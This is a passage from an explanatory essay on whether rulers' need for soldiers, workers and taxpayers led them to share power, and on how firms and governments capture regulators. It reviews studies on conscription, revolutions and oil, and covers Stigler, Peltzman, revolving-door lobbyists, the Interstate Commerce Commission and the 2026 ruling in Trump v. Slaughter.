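A large army doesn't always give a ruler's own subjects leverage. Sweden had the highest ratio in the data, 19 percent in 1632, because it hired so many foreigners. In several major battles near the end of the Thirty Years War, more than four fifths of the soldiers under Swedish command were foreign. Even states that conscripted their own people mostly took the poor, while wealthier men bought substitutes or claimed exemptions until late in the nineteenth century. Weapons that made commoners effective soldiers didn't by themselves win them the vote either. Foot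 soldiers with pikes, longbows and early guns had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, but most European commoners didn't get the vote for another three or four centuries.

Once mass armies existed, conscription seems to have helped men win the vote mainly in wartime, when conscripts risked being killed. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) uses data going back to 1817 on every country and year in which some men still lacked the vote, 1,371 cases in all, and finds 47 extensions of the vote to new classes of men. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in any given year was about 1.5 percent, in war or peace. In a country with conscription, it was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, and the peacetime figure is not statistically different from the figure for countries without conscription.

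Conscription might lead governments to extend the vote for two reasons, which imply different timing. If governments were rewarding men for their sacrifice, they would have extended the vote during the war. If they feared armed men, they would have made concessions after the war, when the troops came home, and included broader reforms such as elected control of the government. Ingesson and colleagues found support only for the reward explanation. They detected no effect of conscription on transitions to democracy in general, even after a war.

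The study also tested whether conscription predicted women's suffrage, and found that it didn't. States conscripted hardly any women, so a link would probably have meant that some hidden third factor was behind both conscription and suffrage. The study's main weakness is its small sample of 47 events, only some of which happened in countries that were at war and had conscript armies.

The value of a vote also depends on what voters can decide. Germany, one of the study's main examples, gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, just after the war with France, but the chancellor answered to the emperor and voters could not remove him. Britain began conscription in 1916 and dropped the property test for male voters in 1918. Both countries rewarded their soldiers with the vote, but only British soldiers got much power from it, because an election there could bring down the government.

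Sharing power may also have helped states raise armies, since people who already had a vote may have been more willing to fight. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people than other states, by a little over one percentage point.

Conscription did not measurably protect democracies from coups. General George Marshall argued in 1945 that an army of citizens was the best guarantee against "a group of schemers". But Argentina had conscription during the coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. French conscripts did refuse to follow officers who rebelled against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s. Ingesson and colleagues regard that as an exception, because conscripts can seldom coordinate a refusal and professional officers are still in command.

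A ruler's need for soldiers may benefit the army as an institution more than the people who serve in it. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that can build a strong army to hold the citizens down, but must then pay the soldiers well or risk that they take over. If the country becomes a democracy anyway, the elected government inherits this army. Like Myanmar's generals, the soldiers doubt that the new government will keep paying them, and they may prefer a coup. A foreign threat can ease this problem, because a government that needs its army for defence has its own reason to keep paying, which makes its promises believable.

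In Guatemala and El Salvador, armies that elites had created to repress the poor became strong enough to set up their own dictatorships. Costa Rica avoided this by disbanding its army in 1949, and its democracy lasted.

### Workers and crowds

People without weapons can still stop work or fill the streets. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave up their monopoly on voting to prevent revolution. Handing out money would have been a less credible offer, because crowds are dangerous only at certain times, such as after a bad harvest or a lost war. Crowds know that the elite can take back whatever it gave once the danger has passed. The vote is more credible because it changes who will make the decisions later.

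Acemoglu and Robinson add in a companion paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, that the redistribution which satisfies the crowd also gives the elite a reason to plan a coup. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

This theory is hard to test because a revolution that reform prevented leaves little trace. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead tested whether revolutions abroad led to wider voting rights at home. They assumed that a revolution in one country makes both rulers and rebels in neighboring countries think that another is possible. Their records cover Europe from 1820 to 1938 and include 16 major revolutionary events. In two of their three measures, an event counts for more if it took place nearby or in a country with a related language.

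Their model also shows why the same scare might produce either votes or prisons. Call the cost of a crackdown *σ*. Let *y*(A) and *y*(D) be the elite's income per period under autocracy and under democracy, and let *β* be its discount factor, like *δ* in the earlier models. The elite prefers reform to repression when

σ > [y(A) − y(D)] / (1 − β)

Suppose democracy would cost the elite 2 units of income per period and β is 0.9, for a total loss of 20. The elite extends the vote if a crackdown would cost 25, but represses if it would cost 15. Anything that makes repression cheaper can therefore lead an elite to use force when it would otherwise have extended the vote, even if the crowd is as large and angry as before.

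In twelve western European countries, each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, rising to around 30 points in the long run. The odds that a country would pass a suffrage reform rose by 75 percent. Some politicians were open about their motives. Lord Grey said the purpose of Britain's reform bill, which became law in 1832, was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In March 1848, the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe and made concessions when a crowd gathered outside his palace.

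Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out in several ways, including by counting each country's liberal writers at home and in exile, and the link between revolutions abroad and reform at home remained. Their estimate of it became somewhat less precise when they allowed for anything that affected all of Europe in a single year. In one of their two analyses, reforms abroad also made reform at home more likely, so imitation may have played a part. The link with revolutions is still good evidence that fear moved elites to share the vote.

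This is weaker evidence that rulers needed workers. The crowds of 1830 and 1848 included students, shopkeepers and craftsmen as well as labourers, and they frightened rulers because they could seize a capital city. Strikes would be a more direct test of whether rulers shared power because they needed people's labour. Aidt and Jensen cite an earlier study linking strikes to suffrage reform in twelve western European countries from 1880, but report that the link does not hold after controlling for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them.

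Employers may also have wanted educated workers, which would have given them a reason to accept public schools and the taxes to pay for them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of theories about the rise of democracy, includes this argument but points out that schools take decades to benefit employers and the benefit is spread over all of them, so no single factory owner had much reason to support schools. A need for educated workers also wouldn't explain why rulers extended the vote, since Prussia made schooling compulsory long before it had anything like a democratic government.

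Crowds can also persuade soldiers and police to stop obeying. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to peaceful movements attracting more people, and more kinds of people, which makes it harder for security forces to treat them all as enemies.

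Peaceful campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 65 percent in the 1990s. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. Governments have learned from one another how to handle protests, and Chenoweth also points out that recent movements have been smaller and have relied more on demonstrations than on strikes. The weaker results of movements that rely on demonstrations fit the idea that rulers respond when they lose something they need, since a general strike stops a government's income, while a march may only embarrass it. The figures can't show whether this idea is right, because people may choose peaceful methods where they already have a good chance of winning.

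Even when soldiers desert a ruler, they may not do so for the protesters' sake. The Egyptian army helped remove Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled for three decades, in February 2011 after less than a month of protests. Two years later it overthrew the elected president who had replaced him.

### Taxpayers and oil

A ruler who needs money may raise more by asking for it than by seizing it. Some scholars explain Europe's early parliaments this way, arguing that people were more willing to pay a tax if they had agreed to it and could watch how the king spent the money. Onorato and colleagues found some evidence that states whose assemblies could refuse taxes or control spending raised larger armies. But most of these assemblies represented people with property, so paying taxes gave influence mainly to those who had a lot to pay.

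Oil provides a modern test, because a government that sells enough of it can fund itself without taxing its citizens and needs only a small share of them to run the wells. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that a leader's sources of revenue affect how they respond to the threat of revolution. Leaders can provide more public goods, or they can restrict the freedoms people need to organise, such as the right to meet and to exchange information. Those restrictions also make it harder to do business, which reduces tax revenue but has little effect on a ruler's income from oil.

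The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test in 2001. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons: citizens who pay little tax and receive generous benefits demand less representation, governments can use oil money to pay for police and soldiers, and oil makes a country rich without the changes in work and education that usually accompany growth.

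Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing rich oil states with other countries proves little, because many of the oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil. They collected much longer records, some going back to the nineteenth century, and followed each country through time. Countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income rose, nor did they do worse than neighbours that lacked such resources. Where Haber and Menaldo found an effect, it more often favoured democracy.

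Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long records mixed two periods. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil, so the host governments still needed other income. Then those governments nationalised the industry and oil prices soared. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely in the later period.

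The reply is persuasive on the main point, since only money that reaches a ruler can free him from depending on taxpayers. There was an independent reason to expect a break in the 1970s, so splitting the data there is less suspicious than it usually is after someone else has found no effect. However, the claim covers only a few decades and a limited number of countries, most of which had never been democracies.

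Norway was already a democracy when drillers found its first major oil field in 1969. It had had parliamentary government since 1884, and all men and women had been able to vote since 1913. The state took a large share of the oil profits, kept taxing its citizens heavily and later put much of the oil money into a public fund. Voters who could already remove a government decided what to do with the money. The evidence on transitions suggests that oil helps dictators avoid sharing power, which is different from helping rulers take power back from people who already have it.

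Norway's example doesn't prove that established democracies are safe, however. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, natural resources make coups against democracies more likely because soldiers who seize the government also get the resource income. This danger should be greatest in a new democracy that inherited a strong army from the previous regime, whereas Norway was an established democracy without such an army.

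### What if rulers stop needing people?

If rulers shared power because they needed people as workers and soldiers, democracy may not outlast that need. Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones formed. Democracy has been widespread for at most two centuries, the same period in which rulers came to rely on industrial workers and mass armies. The democracies of ancient Greece lasted about as long before they disappeared.

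Industry also gave elites less to fear from voters. A parliament elected by peasants could split a large estate into small farms, but it couldn't usefully split up a car factory, and the factory's owner might build the next one abroad. Strikes and uprisings also did far more damage to an industrial economy than to a farming one. If these conditions produced democracy, it might not survive without them.

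Von Knebel's review similarly concludes that, with automation, elites that no longer needed people to staff factories or fight wars might come to see elections as a burden with no benefit. Von Knebel concedes that generalising is risky because democracy is young and there are few cases. Von Knebel also judges it unlikely that fear of the people was the main cause of democracy, but the review deliberately focuses on transitions that rulers led or helped along and leaves out revolutions, which makes that finding easier to reach. Part of the evidence is that gun ownership has little correlation with democracy. Libyans, for example, owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007, yet still needed NATO aircraft to defeat Muammar Gaddafi. But a king can fear a crowd even if it is poorly armed, and Aidt and Jensen's results measure that fear more directly.

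The decline of mass armies is a partial test of the pessimistic conclusion. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. The number of democracies worldwide rose sharply around 1990, two decades after the great powers had begun to need fewer soldiers. If democracies depended on military service to survive, their number should have fallen.

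Women's suffrage also fits the argument poorly. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had neither conscription nor a major war. Switzerland conscripted men for generations but did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, and no sudden need for women explains the date. The argument fits Canada and Britain better. In 1917 Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses, and women's work for the war effort helped some women in Britain win the vote the next year. But women's usefulness can't fully explain why they were enfranchised. Decades of campaigning and parties' search for new supporters probably mattered at least as much.

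The theory that the poor force the rich to concede democracy also fits recent history poorly. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined individual transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of them. Many of the transitions took place in countries with high inequality, where the theory predicts the strongest resistance from elites. The theory also assumes that democracy redistributes from the rich to the poor. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy's effects on inequality are ambiguous, so elites may have had less to lose from it, and the poor less to gain, than the theory implies.

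One way to reconcile all this is to separate how people get rights from how they keep them. Men who won the vote during a war or a revolutionary scare could use it afterwards to legalise unions, fund schools and protect newspapers, which made it easier to resist a government that tried to take their rights away. On this view, people's usefulness to rulers matters most when rights are first won, and a democracy can survive after the conditions that produced it have gone.

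That is encouraging, but the historical test was mild, because in every case so far rulers who lost one reason to bargain with large numbers of people still had others. When Britain stopped conscripting young men, it still needed them to dig coal, drive trains and pay income tax, and its smaller army still consisted of people who could refuse an order. The oil monarchies need few taxpayers, but they hire millions of foreign workers and depend on loyal guards.

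## How do firms and governments capture a regulator?

Regulatory capture means steering a regulator away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it regulates or of those in power. Governments depend on companies for voters' jobs, tax revenue and knowledge of how the companies' equipment works. A company can exploit this dependence without interfering in elections, by influencing the officials who set its prices, inspect its plants or decide who may compete with it. A regulator is often the only body with both the staff and the legal authority to restrain a dominant company, so a company that captures it may face no effective check.

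### Why five firms can beat 100 million people

Suppose a rule limiting imports of some product would raise the profits of five domestic firms by $20 million each and cost each of 100 million consumers $1.50. Together, the firms would gain $100 million and consumers would lose $150 million, leaving the country $50 million worse off. In a referendum where everyone understood the rule, the firms would lose by a huge margin.

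The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the firms may win anyway. Suppose it takes a $5 million campaign to get the rule adopted. A single firm could pay for it all and still come out $15 million ahead, so the campaign can go forward even if the other four contribute nothing. A consumer who spends an hour reading about the rule has already lost more than $1.50. Even a consumer who cares a great deal may leave the effort to others. If one consumer in a hundred gave 50 cents, the opposition would have $500,000, a tenth of the firms' budget.

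The number of firms matters as well as the money at stake. If 5,000 firms shared the same $100 million, each would gain $20,000 and none would pay for the campaign alone. Olson thought large groups could still organise if they offered their members something outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance or a professional journal.

### Regulation as a purchase

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry obtains from political parties in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign money, fundraising and jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters who benefit from each refusal hardly notice. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Later writers have associated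 the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase.

Stigler expected influential industries to seek control over entry above all, because a cash subsidy would attract new firms wanting a share. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the treasury, but that money would have drawn new refiners into the industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start since its creation in 1938. Industries also ask for legally enforced prices and for restrictions on substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine.

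Stigler's best evidence concerned limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight and so had less to fear, and where more roads were well surfaced. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the railway, a difference that is hard to explain on engineering grounds.

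The rest of Stigler's evidence is much weaker than his famous claim suggests. The truck study doesn't show that organised interests alone decided the outcome, because the public also cares about road quality. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, but conceded that the results were "not robust". More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant.

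### Why a regulator stops short of giving an industry everything

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered a less absolute theory in 1976. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, a regulator wants political support from both firms, which want profits, and consumers, who want low prices. A regulator that gives one side everything it wants misses out on support it could have won from the other with a small concession.

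A simplified version shows why. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and at a price of *p* dollars consumers buy 30 − *p* million units. The industry's profit, in millions of dollars, is

(p − 10)(30 − p)

Competition would push the price down to $10 and leave no profit. A monopolist would charge $20 and earn $100 million. If a regulator cuts that price to $18, the industry loses only $4 million while consumers gain $22 million. Further cuts cost the industry more and more for each dollar consumers gain, so the regulator eventually stops.

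Where it stops depends on how much more the regulator cares about a dollar of profit than about a dollar in consumers' pockets. Call this weight *w*. The price that brings the most support is

p = (40w − 30) / (2w − 1)

| Weight on the industry's dollar (w) | Price | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 2 | $16.67 | $89 million |
| 3 | $18.00 | $96 million |
| 10 | $19.47 | nearly $100 million |

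A regulator who values a dollar of industry profit ten times as much as a dollar of benefit to consumers still sets the price slightly below the monopoly level. This does little to protect consumers, since the industry already gets most of the monopoly profit when the regulator values its dollars only twice as much.

Politics also affects which firms within an industry benefit. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more political strength than their output suggested. Other rules favour large firms even when they serve the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples. Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective costs a small innovator relatively more than an established company. The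 American banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but also drove many smaller ones out of business.

### What the regulator doesn't know

In these models, the regulator knows the industry's costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in a 1991 paper on the politics of government decision-making. In their model, a legislature pays a firm to provide a service, and an agency investigates the firm's costs for the legislature.

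Suppose the service costs either $80 million or $100 million to provide, and only the firm knows which. To be sure of getting the service, the legislature has to offer $100 million, so a low-cost firm keeps an extra $20 million, which economists call an information rent. The agency sometimes finds proof that the cost is $80 million. It can't forge such proof, but it can falsely report that it found none.

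The firm would give up to $20 million for that silence. Bribes are illegal, so it has to pay in clumsier ways, such as a well-paid job later on, and perhaps only half of what it spends benefits the official. Its best offer is then worth $10 million to the official, and the legislature could keep the official honest by paying slightly more than that for proof. Few legislatures would dare to do so, but they can make the secret less valuable, for example by reimbursing part of the firm's actual costs instead of paying a fixed price. The firm then has less to gain from keeping the secret, but also less reason to keep its costs down. The public can therefore end up paying more because of the risk of capture, even if no official is ever captured.

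Real agencies rely on firms for far more than cost figures. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak describes a tactic that another scholar, Wendy Wagner, calls "information capture". American agencies have to consider every submission they receive about a proposed rule, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complicated material, all of which may be true. A consumer group with two employees can't answer a thousand pages, and the officials may not have time to check them either. It is difficult to measure how much this sways decisions, because a regulator can't learn about a complex industry without asking the people in it.

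### Threats to sue or leave

A firm can also use lawsuits to discourage an agency from making strict decisions. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule to make it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Two business groups sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it found the commission's analysis of costs and benefits inadequate. An agency that has lost such a case has reason to write its next rule more cautiously, or not to write it at all. But the right to sue also protects firms from agencies that exceed their powers, so a successful lawsuit isn't in itself a sign of capture.

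The threat to leave works best where a firm can choose its regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could switch regulators by changing the type of licence they held, and some of the agencies were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. Kwak considers the Office of Thrift Supervision perhaps the worst offender, because it seems to have courted fee-paying banks with promises of lax treatment. It let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the bank looked healthier than it was and avoided additional restrictions. IndyMac failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

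States compete for firms too. Citibank moved its credit card business to South Dakota because it liked the state's rules. In 1992, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued the bank over late fees she said were illegal in California. After she sued, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest, which under federal law meant that only South Dakota's limits applied. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

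### The revolving door

Many officials later work for the companies they used to regulate, and many lobbyists used to work for politicians. Clients may be paying these people for their expertise or for their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress who later left office. When the member left, the lobbyists lost that connection but kept their expertise.

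Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used data on lobbyists for every half-year from 1998 to 2008. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less revenue after the senator left, a loss of about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting. The researchers compared each of these lobbyists with others connected to the same party and chamber, so a party's loss of power can't easily explain the result. The drop was concentrated among lobbyists whose former bosses had served on the most powerful committees, such as those in charge of taxes and spending. Only 88 lobbyists lost a senator in this period, but the pattern is what we would expect if clients were buying access.

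The study measures what clients pay for access, not what access gets them, and it covers legislators, who can put pressure on a regulator but don't make its decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines officials' own decisions at the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with about two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

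The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in a technical field, so examiners can't easily pick out strong applications from firms they like. Using more than a million applications, Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners who left the office had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more to other firms in their future employer's postal district, which suggests that they were trying to please several possible employers.

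Patent examiners seem to have favoured certain firms because they hoped to work there, not just because they admired the firms' applications. This favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring more. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, whereas examiners who stayed did not. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. If these applications had been better than the rest, the patents should have received more citations.

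Other regulators may behave differently. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that earlier studies of bank examiners mostly found no sign of capture, and that law firms defending companies against the SEC tended to hire its tougher lawyers. Officials can impress future employers by being tough as well as by being lenient. Banning officials from taking such jobs might also discourage talented people from joining the government, so the patent findings don't settle whether a ban would help.

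### Shared outlook

Kwak thinks regulators can come to favour an industry without expecting anything in return, which he calls "cultural capture". He suggests this happens because regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status and listen to people they know socially. For example, a bank's lawyer may have attended the same university as the official regulating the bank, earn several times as much and send her children to the same school.

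Psychologists have found such effects in settings with much less at stake. In one experiment Kwak cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz.

Kwak also tells of a bank executive who in 2010 mistook a visitor for an official from the new consumer protection agency. The visitor, who worked for the bank's main regulator, corrected him, saying, "No, I'm one of you." Until that year, no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so people who cared most about customers had little reason to become bank regulators. Environmental regulation, by contrast, attracts people with strong views about protecting the environment, and critics sometimes accuse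 the environmental agency of being too close to environmental groups.

It is plausible that this affects regulation, but the experiments don't measure the effect. Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it is hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Regulators who agreed with the banks before 2008 may have been influenced by status and friendship, or persuaded by economic arguments that many independent experts also believed.

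### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, which many farmers and merchants accused of charging unfair rates. In 1892 Charles Perkins, the president of a large railway, wanted to get rid of the commission. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who was about to become attorney general, wrote to him that December that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for action, even though the courts had limited it so much that its supervision was mostly nominal. He also expected it to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged.

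In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway leaders welcomed federal regulation because it could enforce the stability they couldn't achieve on their own. Railways had repeatedly tried to end price wars by forming pools, which divided traffic or revenue among competitors, but members cheated and the pools collapsed. On this account, the Interstate Commerce Commission served the railways from the start, so they didn't need to capture it later.

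Other historians found this hard to reconcile with the 1887 act, which banned pools. A railway cartel would be unlikely to ask for such a ban. Edward Purcell argued in 1967 that merchants, shippers, railway managers and other businessmen had fought over the act to protect their own interests. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) described nearly the reverse of capture. After Congress strengthened the commission in 1906 and 1910, the commission refused rate increases while the railways' costs were rising, which in Martin's view deprived them of investment. If he was right, the shippers had more influence than the railways.

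Olney's letter shows that one well-connected lawyer hoped to use the commission, but his forecast fits later decades better than the years before the First World War. In 1920 Congress told the commission to help railways earn a fair return and let it approve pools. In 1935 Congress also gave it control over trucking between states, where it restricted competition for the benefit of firms that already had licences. By Stigler's figures, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959, although applicants filed some 41,000 new requests in between. Mergers probably account for some of the decline, but freight traffic was growing fast and there was no good technical reason to keep small trucking firms out.

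Stigler thought that scolding the commission for favouring railways made as little sense as scolding a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that reformers would have to change the commission's political support to change its behaviour. That support changed within a decade. In 1980 Congress removed most of the controls on trucking, although established firms and the truck drivers' union opposed the change, and in 1995 it abolished the commission. This defeat is hard to explain with a theory in which compact groups reliably beat the public.

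### When a president controls the regulator

Congress designed many American agencies to resist pressure from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, has five seats, and one party may hold at most three of them. Members serve seven years, and by law the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

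President Donald Trump's order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (February 2025) required independent agencies to send important rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It let the president's budget director block spending on particular activities where the law allowed, and it made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every federal employee. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

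A month later Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overturned the 1935 decision. Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

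The Court left open whether Congress could protect some other officials, including those of the Federal Reserve, from removal. On the same day, it ruled that Trump had wrongly dismissed a Federal Reserve governor, but only because the administration had not let her argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

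Presidential control of a regulator is different from capture. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that officials who enforce the law should answer to a president whom voters can remove, and that "independent" agencies often become more obedient to Congress. Independence also doesn't prevent industry influence. Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled that William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, had close connections with timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. A president who could fire such a commissioner might free an agency from capture.

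Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent focused on the opposite risk, that a president would use these agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. She noted that the rule reserving seats for a second party meant little if the president could fire everyone who filled them. The FTC had only two members left, both Republicans.

Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but several agencies can now act against it together. The agencies also still have the broad powers to write rules and judge cases that Congress gave them when it believed they would be independent. Congress granted those powers by simple majorities, but taking them back may require two thirds of both chambers, because a president can veto the attempt.

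One of Gorsuch's examples shows how informal such pressure can be. In September 2025 the chairman of the agency that licenses broadcasters objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that his agency would have more work to do if broadcasters didn't act. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. This happened nine months before the ruling, so the agency's reputation for independence had not prevented it. The ruling makes it easier for a president to demand such threats, because the president can now fire an official who refuses.

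Presidential control of regulatory commissions may also make it easier for firms to capture them. A company that once had to win over several commissions, each with members from both parties, may now need to win over only the White House. That dependence also gives the president leverage over the company. Businesses that fear losing a licence or a merger approval have reason to avoid funding the opposition or broadcasting its complaints, which weakens some of the groups that could resist a government.

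### Pressure on a foreign regulator

A powerful state can also pressure regulators in other countries. The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms may treat rivals and customers, and its Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. Most of the largest companies affected are American. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the digital rules.

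A threat like this gives steelmakers and carmakers facing tariffs a reason to ask Brussels to go easy on an American social network, even though they have no part in the dispute. In December 2025, the United States also targeted individuals. It barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. American officials said they were defending free speech against foreign censorship.

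The European Commission kept enforcing its rules. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion in September and the social network X €120 million in December. Trump denounced the Google fine and threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. In early 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs didn't authorise them. The ruling weakened one of his threats but left him other trade powers.

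These fines show that the pressure didn't stop enforcement. It may still have deterred some cases, but nobody outside the Commission can count the ones it decided not to open. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU also promised not to charge platforms fees for using its telecom networks. It had not adopted such fees, so it is unclear how much it gave up. Canada made a clearer concession in June 2025, when it dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due.

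### What counts as proof?

People use the word "capture" for almost any regulation they dislike. In *Corralling Capture* (2013), the law professor David Freeman Engstrom described the idea as much abused and called for more rigour. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss tried to provide some in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry intended this shift and took steps that plausibly caused it.

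An outcome that pleases the industry does not by itself meet any of these requirements. Airlines may support a safety rule because crashes scare away passengers. Established drug companies may be glad that testing keeps small rivals out, but patients still benefit from the tests. A policy that ends in disaster may have been a reasonable decision when it was made. Kwak, who thinks financial deregulation was a mistake, compares this to American football, where a team that fails to gain a yard on its last attempt may still have been right to try.

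The hardest requirement is to define the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes using the aims of the laws the agency is supposed to carry out, which gives researchers something definite to compare its decisions with. This approach fails if firms shaped the law itself, because the agency could then serve them by following it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak when special interests reduce its benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. The difference affects the remedy, since abolishing a weakly captured agency would make the public worse off.

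By these standards, the patent study is unusually good evidence of a shift in decisions, because it compares the same examiner's treatment of different firms. It is weaker evidence of intent, because Tabakovic and Wollmann found no explicit deals and examiners may have been generous without encouragement from the firms. The IndyMac case is clearer on the public interest, because the agency helped a bank get around restrictions meant to protect the deposit insurance fund.

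The same test can apply to capture by a government, though intent may be easy to establish because presidents often announce what they want from a regulator. Trump's letter to Slaughter shows that he wanted an FTC that shared his priorities. To show that he had captured it, a researcher would need to find that the agency then treated his allies more leniently than other companies that had done the same things.

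## When does economic power become control over the political rules?

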